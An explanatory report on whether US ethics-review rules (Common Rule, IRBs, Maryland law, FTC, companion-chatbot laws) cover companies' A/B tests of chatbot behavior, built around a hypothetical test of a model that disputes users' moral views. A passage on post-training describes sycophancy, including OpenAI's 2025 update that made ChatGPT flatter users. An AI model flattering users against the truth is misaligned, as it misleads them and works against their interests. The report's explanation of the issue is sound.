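# Research ethics review for industry experiments on AI model behavior

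## What is research ethics review, and what counts as an experiment on model behavior?

In research ethics review, a committee examines a planned study on people and can reject it or require changes before it begins. In the United States, the committee is an institutional review board (IRB). A federal policy, the Common Rule, requires researchers to get IRB approval for covered studies that participating federal agencies fund or conduct.

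Companies that run AI chatbots conduct experiments in which they change how a model responds, give the changed version to some users, often chosen at random, and compare what the groups do. The subjects are the users, and sometimes the people around them, not the AI. A university team would normally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before running such an experiment, but a company usually would not.

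### Why ethics review exists

The system grew out of scandals in medicine. The Belmont Report, which set out the system's principles, describes that history. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes it as *Read the Belmont Report*. During the Second World War, physicians and scientists experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. The Nuremberg war crimes trials produced a set of standards for judging those physicians and scientists, the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which became the prototype for many later codes of research ethics.

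In the Tuskegee syphilis study, the US Public Health Service followed poor, rural black men to observe how the disease progresses without treatment. When an effective treatment became generally available during the study, the researchers withheld it from the men to avoid interrupting the project. The study lasted four decades, as Linnet Taylor notes in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. The National Research Act, which became law on July 12, 1974, set up a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commissioners met for four days at the Smithsonian's Belmont Conference Center in February 1976 and monthly over nearly four years, and published their report in April 1979.

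The commissioners settled on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to, such as children. Researchers fail to show respect if they withhold, without a compelling reason, information that someone needs to make a considered judgment. Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximizing possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. The commissioners recognized that finding out what is harmful may itself expose people to harm. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects, while the improved care went mostly to private patients.

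In practice, respect for persons leads to informed consent, beneficence to weighing risks against benefits, and justice to selecting subjects fairly, so that researchers do not pick people because they are easy to reach or manipulate. The commissioners offered the principles as a framework for arguing about hard cases and did not claim that they would decide every one.

### What an IRB does with a proposal

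The Common Rule turned these ideas into procedure. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, dates the rule to 1991 and describes a large revision in 2017, with which researchers have had to comply since January 2019. The regulation itself, in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), lays down a process that runs roughly like this:

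1. The researcher submits a proposal, usually with a draft consent form. If the study falls into one of the categories on an official list and carries no more than minimal risk, the board's chair or a few experienced members can handle it alone. They may approve it or ask for changes, but only the full board can turn it down.
2. Other proposals go to a meeting. The board has at least five members, among them a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may answer questions and nothing more. More than half the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favor.
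3. The board checks the proposal against a list of criteria. The design must keep risks as low as it can. The remaining risks must be reasonable given the benefits to the subjects and the importance of what the researchers expect to learn. The selection of subjects must be fair, and the researcher must seek informed consent unless the board waives it. Where appropriate, the plan must also provide for monitoring the data for safety and protecting privacy.
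4. The board approves, requires changes or refuses, and does so in writing. A refusal must come with reasons, and the researcher gets a chance to reply. The institution's managers can still stop a study that the board has approved. They cannot approve one that it has not.
5. Once the study is running, the researcher must clear any change with the board first, except to remove an immediate hazard. The board looks again at least once a year at most studies that needed a full meeting. It can suspend or end a study that breaks its conditions or that brings unexpected serious harm.

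An IRB can be part of the institution whose research it reviews, and the rule requires only one member from outside. Under the rule, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a study of how to change people's moral opinions would therefore consider the study's possible effects on its participants, but not how somebody might later use the technique.

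Informed consent is agreement to take part, given freely by someone who has first learned the study's purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives. The Belmont Report divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A researcher can fail to meet these requirements by leaving out a risk, describing it in text the subject cannot follow, or making the consequences of refusing too severe. The report suggests judging how much to disclose by the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", a person who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their own care and has to decide whether to help advance knowledge anyway. The subject should also be free to withdraw at any time.

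A study is minimal risk if the harm or discomfort that the researchers anticipate is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition does not depend on how many people take part. A minimal-risk study can take the shorter route in step 1, and minimal risk is one of the conditions for waiving consent. The others, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes them, are that the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver.

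### How a company changes a model's behavior

Model behavior is how a model tends to respond, including its tone, its candor, what it refuses to do, and the stance it takes on contested questions. Developers shape most of this in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, does this. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

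The weight on each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In an invented example, the total score is a weighted sum of accuracy and user approval. A response that disputes the user's opinion scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on approval, the disputing response wins by 0.75 to 0.62. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering response wins by 0.74 to 0.60. The change has made the model more prone to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests, even though nobody wrote an instruction to flatter.

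A company can change a model's behavior faster by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions it places ahead of a conversation, because this requires no retraining. OpenAI therefore started with the system prompt in April 2025, when an update had made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic and restoring the older model was going to take about a day. Companies routinely make both kinds of change. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each combining many smaller adjustments.

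OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a document first released in 2024 that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it partly a description and partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior. Some of its rules are fixed, while many others are defaults that a user or developer can override.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, listed in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports how the company explains each. Faithfulness, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Harm minimization covers firm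 safety limits and attention to foreseeable consequences. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model does not know. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care means attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and it may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully live up to the Model Spec.

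These are statements about model values, the part of model behavior that expresses what the model treats as good, permissible or important. A change that shortens answers or removes exclamation marks doesn't affect values, but one that leads the model to tell users their moral opinions are mistaken does. The distinction can be unclear, since a blunter tone alone may turn a mild reservation into a rebuke. OpenAI accepts that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgments, and that a more intelligent model would not eliminate them.

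Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values also conflict with one another. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns equally against a model that chases immediate approval and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. OpenAI says the model should instead raise considerations the user may have overlooked, for instance before the user sends an angry email, and leave the decision to the user. This does not specify how often or how strongly a model should challenge someone's moral opinions. Two quite different versions of a model could both arguably follow the document, and a company that wants evidence for choosing between them has to test them.

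### Four ways to try out a change

A company can begin by testing a new version of a model without users, so that any bad advice the model gives doesn't reach customers. The company scores the model's answers to collections of prompts, and staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across. OpenAI calls these staff sessions "vibe checks".

Some studies recruit volunteers from outside the company, who know they are taking part and have agreed to it. University researchers would find this kind of study familiar. OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to use an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases. That comes close to this kind of study, though trying an early version of a product is a looser commitment than enrolling in a study.

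An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to groups, called arms, gives each arm a different version of a product, and compares what the users do. Because assignment is random, the arms should be alike in everything else, so a difference too large to be due to chance is caused by the version. OpenAI runs A/B tests on a small share of its users after a candidate model has passed the safety checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

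When a company releases a new model to everyone, it has no comparison group. It can track usage or complaints, but it cannot easily separate the model's effect from that of a news story or a school holiday in the same week. Whether such a release is an experiment depends on how the word is defined. Taylor regards generative AI as an experiment that companies are conducting on society as a whole, and she wants authorities to broaden their definition accordingly.

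The Belmont Report defines research more narrowly, as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, while practice aims to benefit a particular patient or client. A doctor who tries something new is not doing research merely because it is new, but the commissioners wanted any activity with an element of research to be reviewed. They had clinics in mind, and a product update does not fit neatly into either category. In a footnote, they declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left that problem to a successor body. The Common Rule has its own legal definitions of research and human subject, and it can apply to a company's test only if the test meets both.

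### The example test

Imagine a company whose chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, the figure that OpenAI, the largest provider, reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The company suspects that its model is too quick to agree with users about ethics. It trains a version that more readily disputes their moral opinions and gives it to a random 1% of them, which is 12 million people. Another random 1% keep the current version for comparison. The test lasts eight weeks. The company measures how users rate the responses and how often they come back, and it surveys them about their moral views.

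For example, a woman might write that she owes nothing to her estranged father, who is ill, and ask for help with a message telling him that she will not visit. The current version helps her write it, while the new version first tells her that it thinks she is wrong about what she owes him, explains why, and then offers to help. She may find this useful or insulting, and she may change her mind. Her decision will also affect her father, who has never used the product.

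The test is large enough to detect small effects. With 12 million people in each arm, chance alone would rarely move a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a user returned in the final week, by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The company could therefore detect a shift of 0.1 percentage points, or 12,000 people in one arm. The survey would be less precise. If 1% of each arm answered, the margin of error would be ten times as wide, and the users whom the new version had driven away might be the least likely to reply. At this scale, a harm that affected one user in 100,000 would reach 120 people in the arm with the new version. The set-up leaves open whether the company tells anyone in either arm that the test is under way.

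## When does US law require ethics review of a company's experiment?

No federal law makes everyone who experiments on people get approval first. The Common Rule requires approval for research with a tie to the federal government. A company deciding whether the rule applies to a test has to work through these questions:

1. Does a federal agency conduct or support the study, and is the company "engaged" in it?
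2. Is the activity "research"?
3. Does it involve a "human subject"?
4. Does an exemption apply?

A company that takes no federal research money can usually stop after question 1. The other questions still matter in practice, because universities and some companies apply the rule's definitions to studies it does not cover.

### Federal support

Under section 46.101(a), the Common Rule applies to human research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal department or agency that has formally adopted it. (Section numbers here follow HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).) The words "subject to regulation" therefore cover a regulated company's research only if the agency regulating it has adopted the rule. *There Oughta Be a Law* (Meyer, 2020, Journal of Law, Medicine & Ethics) lists sixteen departments and agencies that had signed on to the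 revised rule by October 2019, including HHS, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. The list does not include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) in HHS interprets and enforces the rule. Under OHRP's terms for institutions, "supported" generally means that the government provides funding or other material support. Free time on a government supercomputer might count. Under section 46.101(c), the head of the department or agency makes the final decision in doubtful cases.

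The rule applies to individual studies, not to whole companies. If a chatbot company accepts a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is part of HHS, for a study of loneliness, it needs IRB approval for that study unless an exemption applies. The grant does not extend the rule to the A/B tests the company runs on its other users, and neither would selling a chatbot to the Defense Department.

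Before doing covered, nonexempt research, an institution must file a Federalwide Assurance, a written commitment to follow the rule. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* reports 12,533 active assurances in February 2025. Approval means only that the institution has submitted the right documents, and OHRP warns against treating it as a finding of compliance.

### Engagement

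Several institutions may work on one study, and only those "engaged" in it need an assurance and IRB approval. An institution can be any public or private entity, so companies can be engaged too. Guidance that HHS issued in 2008, *Engagement of Institutions in Human Subjects Research*, explains the test. An institution is generally engaged if its employees or agents do any of these things for the purposes of the research:

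- obtain data about the subjects by intervening or interacting with them, which includes manipulating their environment;
- obtain identifiable private information about them;
- obtain their informed consent.

An institution that receives the HHS award directly is engaged even when another institution does all the work with subjects.

The guidance also lists activities that do not make an institution "engaged" in research. An institution may tell people that a study exists, let outside researchers use its premises, or release identifiable records to researchers elsewhere. It can also perform a routine service for researchers, such as transcribing interviews, as long as its staff would not earn authorship for the work and do not administer the intervention being tested. A chatbot company that delivered an experimental model to users on a university's behalf would not meet that last condition.

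### What counts as research

Section 46.102(l) defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation," that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." An A/B test is systematic, and the definition includes testing, so whether it counts as research depends on whether it is designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A finding that people soften their moral opinions when a machine disputes them is about people in general, and other researchers could build on it, whereas a finding that version B of a chatbot keeps more users than version A is about one product.

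Whether an activity is research depends on the purpose it was designed for. Two companies could run identical tests on their users, and only the one that set out to learn something general would be doing research. Random assignment is not enough to make an activity research. Meyer cites hospitals that have run randomized projects to improve their own care and treated them as quality improvement. OHRP has also advised hospitals that an intention to publish does not by itself turn quality improvement into research.

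This gives a company some room to choose, because the company writes the statement of purpose. But an activity that meets the definition is research even if the program it belongs to goes by another name, and under the rule some service programs include research. General knowledge also doesn't have to be the only aim. For example, a company may want both to pick the better model and to learn how people respond to moral disagreement.

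The same section excludes four kinds of activity from the definition: journalism and similar scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigations, and authorized national security operations. It has no exclusion for product testing.

### Who counts as a human subject

Section 46.102(e) defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducting research does either of two things. The first is to obtain information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then use, study or analyze it. Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment that are performed for research purposes." Giving someone a different chatbot for research purposes seems to fit this description easily. The second is to obtain, use, study, analyze or generate identifiable private information, which requires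 no contact with the person.

Only the second way depends on whether people can be identified. A company that randomly assigns users to a new model and studies their reactions has intervened, so it remains within the definition even if it deletes their names. An academic who took no part in the experiment and receives only the results, without names, can fall outside the definition.

Information is identifiable if the investigator can readily ascertain whose it is. This test is unreliable for chat logs, because a user who never gives a name may still mention a job, a town and an illness. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators worry AI makes it easier to identify people in data that researchers had considered anonymous. The rule requires the agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years.

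### Exemptions

Section 46.104(d) lists eight categories of exempt research. The one closest to an experiment on chatbot users is 46.104(d)(3), for "benign behavioral interventions". To qualify, a study must meet all of these conditions:

- The subjects are adults who agree in advance to the intervention and to the collection of information.
- The researcher collects the information through the subjects' spoken or written responses, including data entry, or through audiovisual recording.
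- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It is unlikely to do significant lasting harm, and the researcher has "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing."
- The researcher records the data so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, or disclosure of their responses could not reasonably damage them (for instance in their jobs or reputations), or an IRB carries out a limited review of the privacy protections.
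- If the study deceives subjects about its nature or purpose, they have agreed beforehand to be misled or kept unaware.

The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and dividing a small sum of cash with someone else. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of outside experts that advised HHS, discussed the exemption in *A Guidance and Educational Tool for Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2017). The committee explained that the exemption is for studies where IRB review would add little, because the risk is low and the subjects' advance agreement already respects their autonomy. It also read "brief" as limiting only the intervention, so a researcher could follow subjects for months after a ten-minute task.

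A typical A/B test lacks that advance agreement. It may also rely on records of what users did, such as whether they logged in again, and such records are not clearly "responses" under the exemption.

Other exemptions cover some of the research a company might do. A survey is usually exempt under 46.104(d)(2), but only if the study contains no intervention. Research on normal teaching methods in ordinary educational settings is exempt under (d)(1), which could cover a classroom comparison of two AI tutors if neither was likely to hinder the students' learning. Under (d)(4), researchers can reuse existing private information if they record it without identifiers and don't contact the subjects or try to re-identify them.

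Section 46.104(d)(5) exempts federal projects that evaluate or improve public benefit programs, as long as the agency lists them publicly before they start. An agency comparing two chatbots that help people apply for benefits might qualify. Paragraph (d)(6) exempts taste tests of food, but no exemption covers consumer tests of software. Companies have had little reason to ask for one, since federal money rarely pays for such tests.

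### How review reaches studies without federal money

Research without federal funding comes under IRB review mainly through university policy. For years, the Federalwide Assurance form had a box that a US institution could check to apply the Common Rule to all its nonexempt human research, whoever paid for it. According to Meyer, between 74% and 90% of institutions historically did so. Many others extended the rule through their own policies, and HHS acknowledged in 2017 that almost all institutions already required IRB review of research without Common Rule funding. A professor with no grant therefore usually still needs IRB review.

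Universities also use the engagement test. Michigan State University's human research office (MSU HRPP) typically applies the 2008 guidance to the university's own people. It considers whether someone is acting on the university's behalf, and does not decide based on the location of the research alone.

Journals add some pressure to get ethics review, because many ask authors to state that an ethics board approved the study or found it exempt. But journals receive the paper after the experiment is over, and their policies don't apply to a company that never submits one.

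App stores can require review earlier. Meyer points to Apple's App Store guidelines, which require apps that conduct health-related research on people to get approval from an independent ethics board. This rule could cover a test of how a companion chatbot affects depression, but probably not a test of how users respond to moral disagreement.

Some companies have hired commercial IRBs voluntarily. The genetic testing company 23andMe sent much of its research to an independent board, including work on non-identifiable data that the Common Rule would not have covered even at a university. Meyer also cites a 2016 Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft and Fitbit used outside boards for some projects and reviewed most of the rest internally. A commercial board may apply the same criteria as a university's, but the company still decides which studies to send. If the Common Rule doesn't cover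 a study, the rule doesn't prevent the company from running it after the board rejects it.

### How an academic can help without triggering review

A university researcher can contribute to a company's experiment without IRB review if the university does not count as engaged in the research. Under the 2008 guidance, researchers can analyze the company's data without engaging the university if the company replaces names with codes, keeps the key, and agrees with the university never to release the key to them. They can also write up the results, since authoring a paper about a study does not engage an institution.

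According to Meyer, Cornell researchers collaborated with Facebook in this way on its 2012 experiment with users' emotions, which a later section covers.

Neither of the guidance's lists mentions designing the experiment. A psychologist could choose the hypothesis, specify how the two versions of a model should differ and draft the survey, and under the general test her university would not be engaged as long as the company handled all contact with users and all identifiable data. One argument for drawing the line there is that the people who deal with subjects or hold their records are the ones who can directly expose them to harm. Another is that a university could hardly review every piece of advice its staff give. However, the person who decides what will happen to the subjects seems at least as responsible as the person who handles their data. OHRP warns that engagement depends on the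 facts of each study, so a cautious university could still decide that it is engaged.

OHRP wrote this guidance for studies that HHS conducts or supports. At least one institution must be engaged in those studies, so if the psychologist's university is not, another institution is responsible for the nonexempt research. Privately funded studies have no such requirement. The university can correctly conclude that it is not engaged, the company can correctly conclude that the rule does not cover it, and then no board reviews the experiment.

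### Attempts to extend the rule

HHS has twice suggested widening the Common Rule. In July 2011 it asked for comments on a plan under which any US institution that received some human-research funding from a Common Rule agency would have to apply the rule to all its human research. The formal proposal of September 2015 would have extended the rule only to clinical trials at such institutions, regardless of who paid for them. The final rule of January 2017 dropped the extension.

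HHS wanted to extend the rule so that clinical trials would have similar protections regardless of who funded them, since the funding source does not change the danger to subjects. It could also point to the Public Health Service Act, which requires applicants for certain grants to have an IRB that reviews research "conducted at or supported by such entity". Read literally, that phrase could include a grant recipient's privately funded studies.

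But commenters pointed out that almost all institutions already reviewed such research under their own policies, so a mandate would achieve less. The extension also conflicted with another aim of the revision, which HHS described in 2015 as reducing "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators". HHS eventually said that the idea needed further deliberation and was "not appropriate to include in a final rule at this time" (quoted in Meyer).

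Neither version would have changed much for AI companies. Both applied to institutions with federal funding for human research, so a company without such funding would not have been covered. The 2015 version was also limited to clinical trials, which section 46.102(b) defines as studies that assign people to interventions to evaluate effects on "biomedical or behavioral health-related outcomes." A test of whether a chatbot makes users more dependent on it might qualify, but a test of customer satisfaction would not. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover companies that take no federal money.

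The 2017 decision also led HHS to announce plans to remove the checkbox from the assurance form. HHS reasoned that the checkbox did little for consistency because checking it was optional. OHRP later explained that it had delayed the change so that institutions could coordinate with their state legislatures. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) listed the removal among its proposed changes. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) announced that the new form was coming and that the electronic system would go offline on March 12 and was due back on March 23.

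OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, last reviewed on March 5, 2026, applies only to research that a Common Rule department or agency conducts or supports. It no longer has a box for voluntarily extending that coverage to other research. Older answers on the HHS website still describe the voluntary extension, but they carry a notice that they do not fully reflect the current form.

Institutions can still apply the rule to all their research as internal policy, and OHRP expects that some will, but the federal government no longer oversees research covered only by that policy. When a university had checked the box, OHRP could investigate its privately funded studies, including one with an AI company. Now the university alone enforces its policy in those studies, unless another law applies. A company with an assurance can also no longer get federal oversight of its own A/B tests by checking the box. One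 commenter warned that the change would also affect which research state law covers in places such as Virginia, and OHRP acknowledged that this might happen in some states.

### Enforcement

OHRP rarely investigates, even when a study is covered. It closed 15 evaluations in 2016 (including some it opened without a specific cause), one in 2017, one in 2018, and two in 2019 by the time Meyer wrote. A trade newsletter that Meyer cites counted one investigation for 2013.

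These figures leave out much routine compliance work. Institutions must report their own serious or continuing violations and any unexpected problems, and they often fix the cause without a federal investigation. OHRP published statistics on these reports and the institutions' corrections for 2008 to 2014. But self-reporting depends on institutions being candid about their failures.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reported that the Trump administration's cuts in the spring of 2025 left OHRP with about 10 people, compared with about 40 at full strength. The group added that the office had never had enough resources to conduct many inspections or issue much formal guidance.

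HHS also dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, effective July 18, 2025. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that Klote had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study provisions of the revised rule. OHRP still issues newsletters and processes assurances, but it has much less capacity to work out how a rule written for clinics and laboratories should apply to chatbots.

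SACHRP, the advisory committee that had interpreted the exemption for benign interventions, has also been terminated. OHRP's *SACHRP Committee* page gives the date as March 31, 2025. The committee's volunteers had advised the government since 2003, and their recent work included guidance on AI in human subjects research, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). HHS had already canceled the committee's March 19 meeting.

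### The example test, run twice

In the first case, the company in the example test works alone and pays for the study itself. No federal agency conducts or supports the study, so the Common Rule does not apply and the company can start immediately.

The answers to the other questions show how much depends on the funding. Choosing between two versions of a model sounds like product development, but the company also surveys users about their moral views. If it hopes to learn how people in general respond when an AI disputes their ethics, the test is research. The users who get the new version are then human subjects because the company has altered their environment for research purposes. The users it surveys in the comparison arm are also human subjects.

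It is harder to say whether the estranged father is also a subject. He may be one if researchers read his daughter's conversation and can tell who he is, because they have then obtained identifiable private information about him. He is not a subject if they only count how often she returns, even though the test may determine whether he gets a visit. An IRB would weigh the test's benefits against its risks to subjects. The rule does require reports of unexpected problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but the harm may already have happened by then.

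The exemption for benign interventions would not cover the test. The company has not asked users to agree to take part, and the random 1% may include minors. Eight weeks is also long for a "brief" intervention, and the company has good reason to expect that telling people their moral opinions are wrong will offend some of them. If the test had federal funding, it would probably need IRB approval, although the board might waive consent.

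Now suppose that a university psychologist joins. The result depends on the money and on what she does.

| Arrangement | Who has to get approval |
|---|---|
| An NIH grant to the university supports the test, and the company delivers the two versions | Both institutions are engaged, and each needs an assurance and IRB approval |
| No federal money; she surveys users or reads identifiable chats | The Common Rule does not apply, but her university's policy probably requires IRB approval of her part |
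| No federal money; she analyzes coded data and cannot get the key | Probably nobody |
| No federal money; she only helps write the paper | Probably nobody |
| No federal money; she works as a private consultant in her own time | Probably nobody, unless the university considers her to be acting on its behalf |

In the first arrangement, the institutions may share one IRB to avoid duplicating work. The company's staff administer the intervention, so the company cannot claim that it only provides a service.

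The second arrangement may protect users less than it appears to. When an institution is engaged in only part of a joint study, its IRB must review that part and can choose whether to review the rest. If the psychologist's part is the survey, the board could approve her questions and how she stores the answers without examining the model that argues with 12 million people.

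## Which other laws reach experiments on users?

The Common Rule applies to federally funded research, and companies testing their own chatbots rarely take federal money. Other laws apply based on factors such as where the users live, what the company has told them, or whose data it handles. State laws in Maryland and Virginia come closest to requiring university-style review.

### Maryland's statute

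Maryland's House Bill 917, which took effect on October 1, 2002, requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even research those regulations would not otherwise cover. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025) reproduces the text, and Counsel Stack's *Maryland Statutes § 13-2002* lists the provision as current in 2026. Virginia also extends the federal requirements to privately funded research.

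The statute borrows the federal definitions of "research" and "human subject", so a company still has to ask whether its test meets them and whether an exemption applies, but not whether the research has federal support. In a letter to the governor about the bill, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) advised that the federal exemptions would still apply. He said that anyone relying on one needs a reasonable process for deciding what is exempt, and he quoted federal advice that researchers should not make that decision themselves. He also concluded that the special federal rules for research on children apply regardless of funding. Those rules generally require a parent's permission, which matters for a chatbot with teenage users.

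Maryland also requires an IRB to let anyone inspect the minutes of its meetings within 30 days of a request, with confidential material removed. The federal rule has no such requirement.

The state's attorney general enforces the law by suing to prevent unlawful research. The statute sets no fines. The attorney general may not duplicate federal enforcement or sue after a federal agency has determined that an investigation is not warranted.

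The law's reach beyond Maryland is less clear. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal Note* (2002) describes it as protecting research subjects "in the State", while a summary by the Maryland Attorney General refers to research conducted in Maryland. The operative text contains neither phrase. A company in California could argue that it conducts its research in California, even if some of the users whose chatbot it changes are in Baltimore.

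### The letters about Facebook and OkCupid

In January 2012, Facebook filtered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotional posts from friends affected what the users wrote. The dating site OkCupid told some users they were compatible with people its algorithm considered bad matches. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann describes both as social psychology experiments because the companies manipulated people's environments to test their reactions.

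In September 2014, James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry sent a letter to the state's attorney general, Douglas Gansler. They argued that Facebook and OkCupid had done research on people in Maryland without informed consent or IRB approval, and so had broken the 2002 law. According to MediaPost, they wanted a court order against any further experiments on users without informed consent. Grimmelmann had also asked both companies for their IRB minutes. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not reply, which he took as an admission that neither had an IRB.

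Facebook answered that neither the Common Rule nor the Maryland law applied to research done in these circumstances. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* defends the companies more fully, arguing that Facebook and OkCupid were trying to improve their own services and so had not designed the tests to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Facebook's lawyer had repeatedly called the experiment "research", but calling an activity research does not make it meet the legal definition. Techdirt warns that Grimmelmann's reading would require an IRB for a blog that rotates headlines to see which gets more clicks, and for a company that asks people whether they prefer Coke or Pepsi.

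The soda example is weak because the federal rules exempt most taste tests, and Maryland law keeps those exemptions. The headline example is better, but a blogger who only wants to know which headline works is probably not seeking generalizable knowledge. It is harder to say the same of Facebook, which worked with academics and published the results in a scientific journal as evidence of emotional contagion through social networks, a claim about people in general. OkCupid has a stronger case than Facebook because it was checking whether its own matching worked.

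The statute has no exception for product testing, although Schroeder (2016), in *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, describes one and expects it to be Facebook's best defense of its experiment. A company can argue only that its product testing falls outside the definition of research, and that argument may fail if the company also wanted to learn something general.

Gansler said that his office would review the allegations and wanted to meet the companies. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* quotes him as saying that the companies had already stopped. He wanted to know whether users had received enough notice and whether the companies planned anything similar. When Schroeder wrote in spring 2016, the complaint had not led to formal legal action, so there was no ruling from it on whether an online experiment counts as research under the law, or whether having users in Maryland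 is enough for the law to apply.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against most companies that use unfair or deceptive practices. It does not need to show that an activity is research, and it does not approve experiments in advance.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The clearest case would be a company that says it never experiments on users without asking and then does so, because the FTC could compare the company's conduct with a specific promise. Published descriptions of how a model behaves could also be deceptive if the company secretly gives some users a version that behaves quite differently.

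A company that says nothing about its experiments is a harder case. Grimmelmann and Henry told the FTC in 2014 that reasonable consumers would want to know about research before deciding whether to use a service. In a survey that year by Stuart Schechter and Cristian Bravo-Lillo, 57% of respondents who knew about the Facebook experiment said they would not want someone they cared about to be included. This result shows that many people disliked the experiment, but not that they would have left Facebook over it. Chatbot users probably also expect the company to keep adjusting the chatbot.

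The test for unfairness is in the FTC Act itself, as Kuhs (2016), in *Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing*, sets out. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The second condition is easy to meet because users can hardly avoid an experiment they don't know about. The main obstacle is the first condition, substantial injury. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A test version that encouraged self-harm would be a plausible case, but one that mildly annoyed people would not.

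The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, also filed a complaint about Facebook's experiment, asking the FTC to investigate and to stop any deceptive practices. An FTC settlement over earlier privacy violations already required Facebook to get express consent before overriding users' privacy preferences and to submit to audits for twenty years. Facebook maintained that the settlement did not cover the experiment. According to Schroeder, EPIC's complaint had not led to formal action either as of spring 2016.

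The FTC can order a company to change its conduct, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It can seek fines if the company breaks an order or a specific rule, but there is no rule about experiments on users. Congress has not passed the DETOUR bill, which would create one for large platforms. Kuhs observes that outsiders therefore have to discover each experiment and complain about it separately.

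### Companion-chatbot laws

New York and California have passed laws aimed at chatbots that people use for companionship or emotional support. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Neither requires consent, ethics review or public notice when a company tests a new version on its users.

New York requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general enforces these requirements. California also requires a suicide protocol, and operators there must disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. Its law adds protections for minors and allows people to sue if a violation injures them.

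These duties apply during a test. A company could not switch off the suicide protocol for 1% of users to see what happened. It could test a warmer or more argumentative companion, as long as every version kept the required safeguards.

### The EU's rules on real-world testing

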